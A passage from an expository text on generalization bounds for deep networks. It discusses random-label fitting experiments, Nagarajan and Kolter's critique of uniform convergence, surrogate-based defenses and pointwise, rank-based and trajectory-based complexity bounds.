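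The second theorem covers inputs close to a surface of dimension d* inside the d-dimensional space. The rate then has d* in place of d, which avoids the enormous numbers in the table. If images with 784 pixels stayed close enough to a 10-dimensional surface, the number of examples for p = 1 would fall from 10⁷⁸⁶ to 10¹², again ignoring constants and logarithms. The allowed distance from the surface shrinks as m grows.

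Other results require less width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves optimal rates for deep networks under what it calls mild overparameterization. The networks are trained by gradient descent or by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples. The analysis extends results for shallow networks, and the goal is to match the rates known for kernel methods, which fit a linear combination of fixed features. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with smooth activations trained by the same two methods.

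### Classes that can fit any labels

In the regression theorems, the network grows slowly enough that ln N stays small compared with m. Large classifiers break this condition. Even the example network with 322,001 parameters can label some set of at least 196,000 points in every possible way, while MNIST has 60,000 training images.

This rules out any useful bound that holds for every network in the class and every distribution. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over 196,000 points that the class shatters, and we draw 60,000 examples. About 74% of the points never appear in the sample. Some network in the class labels the sample correctly and every other point incorrectly, so the gap between its training and test error is about 0.74.

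Real images might be easier than such a worst case. Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained standard networks by stochastic gradient descent, with the settings used for the true labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but their test error was 90%, the same as for random guessing. When only some of the labels were random, the networks again reached zero training error, and the test error rose towards 90% as the share of random labels increased. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and training on these began to converge sooner than training on real images with random labels.

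The result also matters for networks trained on the true labels, because the Rademacher complexity of a class does not depend on the labels. If a class of classifiers with outputs −1 and 1 can fit almost any signs on the training images, its complexity is close to 1, and the bound is vacuous for the true labels as well. The number of labelings the class can produce on these images also grows exponentially with m, so a covering-number bound does not help either.

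*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that even the deep networks that training can reach do not form a simple class. If they did, the class's gap would be small, and the networks could not have fitted random labels. This argument applies to any fixed class that contains both the networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels. Training on true labels may still lead to a simpler part of the class, such as one with smaller weight norms. Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, does not seem to be the main cause of a small gap, since Zhang and colleagues found that it can improve the test error but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

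### What Nagarajan and Kolter proved

A bound that uses the norms of the trained weights could in principle separate the two cases. But *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports experiments in which such bounds could increase with the training set size m while the test error fell. This can happen because the norms may depend on m. For example, if the product of the spectral norms grew like m^(3/4), a bound proportional to that product divided by √m would grow like m^(1/4). Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), considers whether networks have unusual margins only near their training points, but finds no strong evidence that they do.

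The paper's main theoretical result concerns uniform convergence, which requires training and expected error to be close for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter construct learning problems in which gradient descent finds classifiers with test error below some small ε. They then apply uniform convergence to the smallest reasonable class, which contains only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs, and the guarantee is still worse than 1 − ε. The constructions include linear classifiers and neural networks, all with more parameters than training examples.

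In an artificial example, the inputs are uniformly distributed on [0, 1] and every label is 0. Given a sample x₁, …, xₘ, the learning rule outputs the function that equals 1 at the mirrored points 1 − x₁, …, 1 − xₘ and 0 everywhere else. Its training error and expected error are both 0. But the mirrored sample is just as likely as the original, and the function learned from it equals 1 exactly at x₁, …, xₘ. On the original sample, that function has a training error of 1 and an expected error of 0. For almost every sample, the class of possible outputs therefore contains a function with a gap of 1 between training and expected error, although the function the rule learns from that sample has no gap.

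The result is about two-sided uniform convergence, which also rules out a training error far above the expected error. A user of the classifier only needs to rule out the reverse. In the mirrored example, the expected error never exceeds the training error. In Nagarajan and Kolter's setting, every classifier in the class has an expected error below ε, so a one-sided bound of ε holds trivially. Using that bound in practice would require already knowing that the expected error is small.

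Nagarajan and Kolter proved that two-sided uniform bounds are vacuous in particular constructed problems, but later summaries sometimes claim more. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, write that Nagarajan and Kolter proved every uniform bound over a fixed set of networks to be vacuous in deep learning. The regression theorems above are a counterexample to this general claim, since they use uniform bounds over fixed classes of deep networks and still give optimal rates.

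Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, show that uniform convergence can still be useful in such problems if we apply it to a different function. They replace the learned classifier h with a surrogate h′, which may fit the training data less well but belongs to a class with a uniformly small gap. Then

er(h) = êr(h′) + [er(h′) − êr(h′)] + [er(h) − er(h′)].

Uniform convergence bounds the first bracket, but the second needs a separate argument. In the mirrored example, the constant 0 is a suitable surrogate. It has the same expected error as the learned function, and its class contains only one function, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough.

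Negrea and colleagues construct surrogates in two general ways, by averaging over part of the randomness in the training data or by using the classifier that training would have produced from labels without noise. They use these surrogates to bound the error of a classifier that fits its training data perfectly and does not belong to any fixed class for which a tight two-sided bound holds. The averaged noisy network of the previous section could also serve as a surrogate, provided that the noise hardly changes the predictions. It is difficult to find a surrogate for a given network and prove that its expected error is close to the original's.

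### A separate complexity for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, let the bound differ from one network to another. They choose a probability distribution π over networks before seeing the data. The complexity of a network f at scale ε is

ln(1/π(f, ε)),

where π(f, ε) is the probability that a network drawn from π lies within ε of f. A network with many near-equivalents has low complexity. With high probability, the gap of every f is at most of order

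ε + √( ln(1/π(f, ε))/m )

at the best scale ε for that f, apart from a small term for the confidence level. Covering numbers are the worst case of this measure. If π gives equal probability to the N members of a sup-norm cover, at least one of them lies within ε of f, so π(f, ε) is at least 1/N and the complexity is at most ln N.

For a fully connected network with layer widths d₀, d₁, …, d_L, where d₀ is the number of inputs, the bound on the gap is roughly

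√( (1/m) · Σᵢ (dᵢ + dᵢ₋₁) · ρᵢ₋₁ ), i = 1, …, L.

Here ρᵢ₋₁ is the effective rank of the outputs of layer i − 1, the number of directions in which they vary appreciably over the data. If the inputs and all hidden layers of the 322,001-parameter network had an effective rank of 10, the sum would be 22,850. With 60,000 examples, the bound would be about 0.62, ignoring constants and logarithms. Replacing the sum with the number of weights gives 2.3.

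In this proof, Li and Xu still treat the layers one by one, replacing one at a time to write the difference between two networks as an exact sum with one term per layer. Changes to a weight matrix matter only in the directions that the previous layer's outputs occupy, so the cover needs to be fine only in those directions. The directions depend on the earlier layers' weights, so the proof also covers the possible subspaces they span. This adds about as much to the bound as covering the weights within one subspace.

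In their experiments, the effective ranks fell during training, and the bound decreased as the networks grew. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective rank near zero. The bound holds for every setting of the weights, so for a fully connected network that fits random labels in ten classes, the sum over layers must be of order m, up to logarithms.

The bound that Li and Xu prove without further conditions also depends on the unknown distribution of the inputs, so we cannot calculate it from the training set alone. Their second theorem uses only the training set but assumes that the relevant subspaces can be estimated accurately enough from the sample. They leave open the problem of verifying this condition from simpler properties of the features.

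The bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey limit the class to the set of weights that training visits. They have the general form

√( (complexity of the visited set + its dependence on the data + ln(1/δ))/m ).

One measure of complexity is the fractal dimension of the set of parameters visited during training, which describes how quickly the set's covering number grows as the scale shrinks. The fractal dimension of the full parameter space is the number of parameters, but the training path can have a much lower one. Another measure is the sum of a power of the line lengths in the shortest network connecting the visited points, which is small when the points lie close together.

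The path's dependence on the data is often harder to bound than its complexity. A run of a million steps visits at most a million settings of the weights, so its covering number is at most a million at any scale, and the logarithm of the covering number is at most 13.8. In the mirrored example, the visited set contains a single function, but the entire sample can be recovered from that function, so the standard measure of dependence is infinite. Leroux and colleagues call this dependence term intractable for practical training methods. The most recent work they describe replaces it with a stability assumption, which limits how much the losses along the path can change when a few training examples change.

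These bounds assign one complexity to the whole training path, without splitting it by layer. The architecture affects them only through that path and through how sensitive the loss is to the weights.
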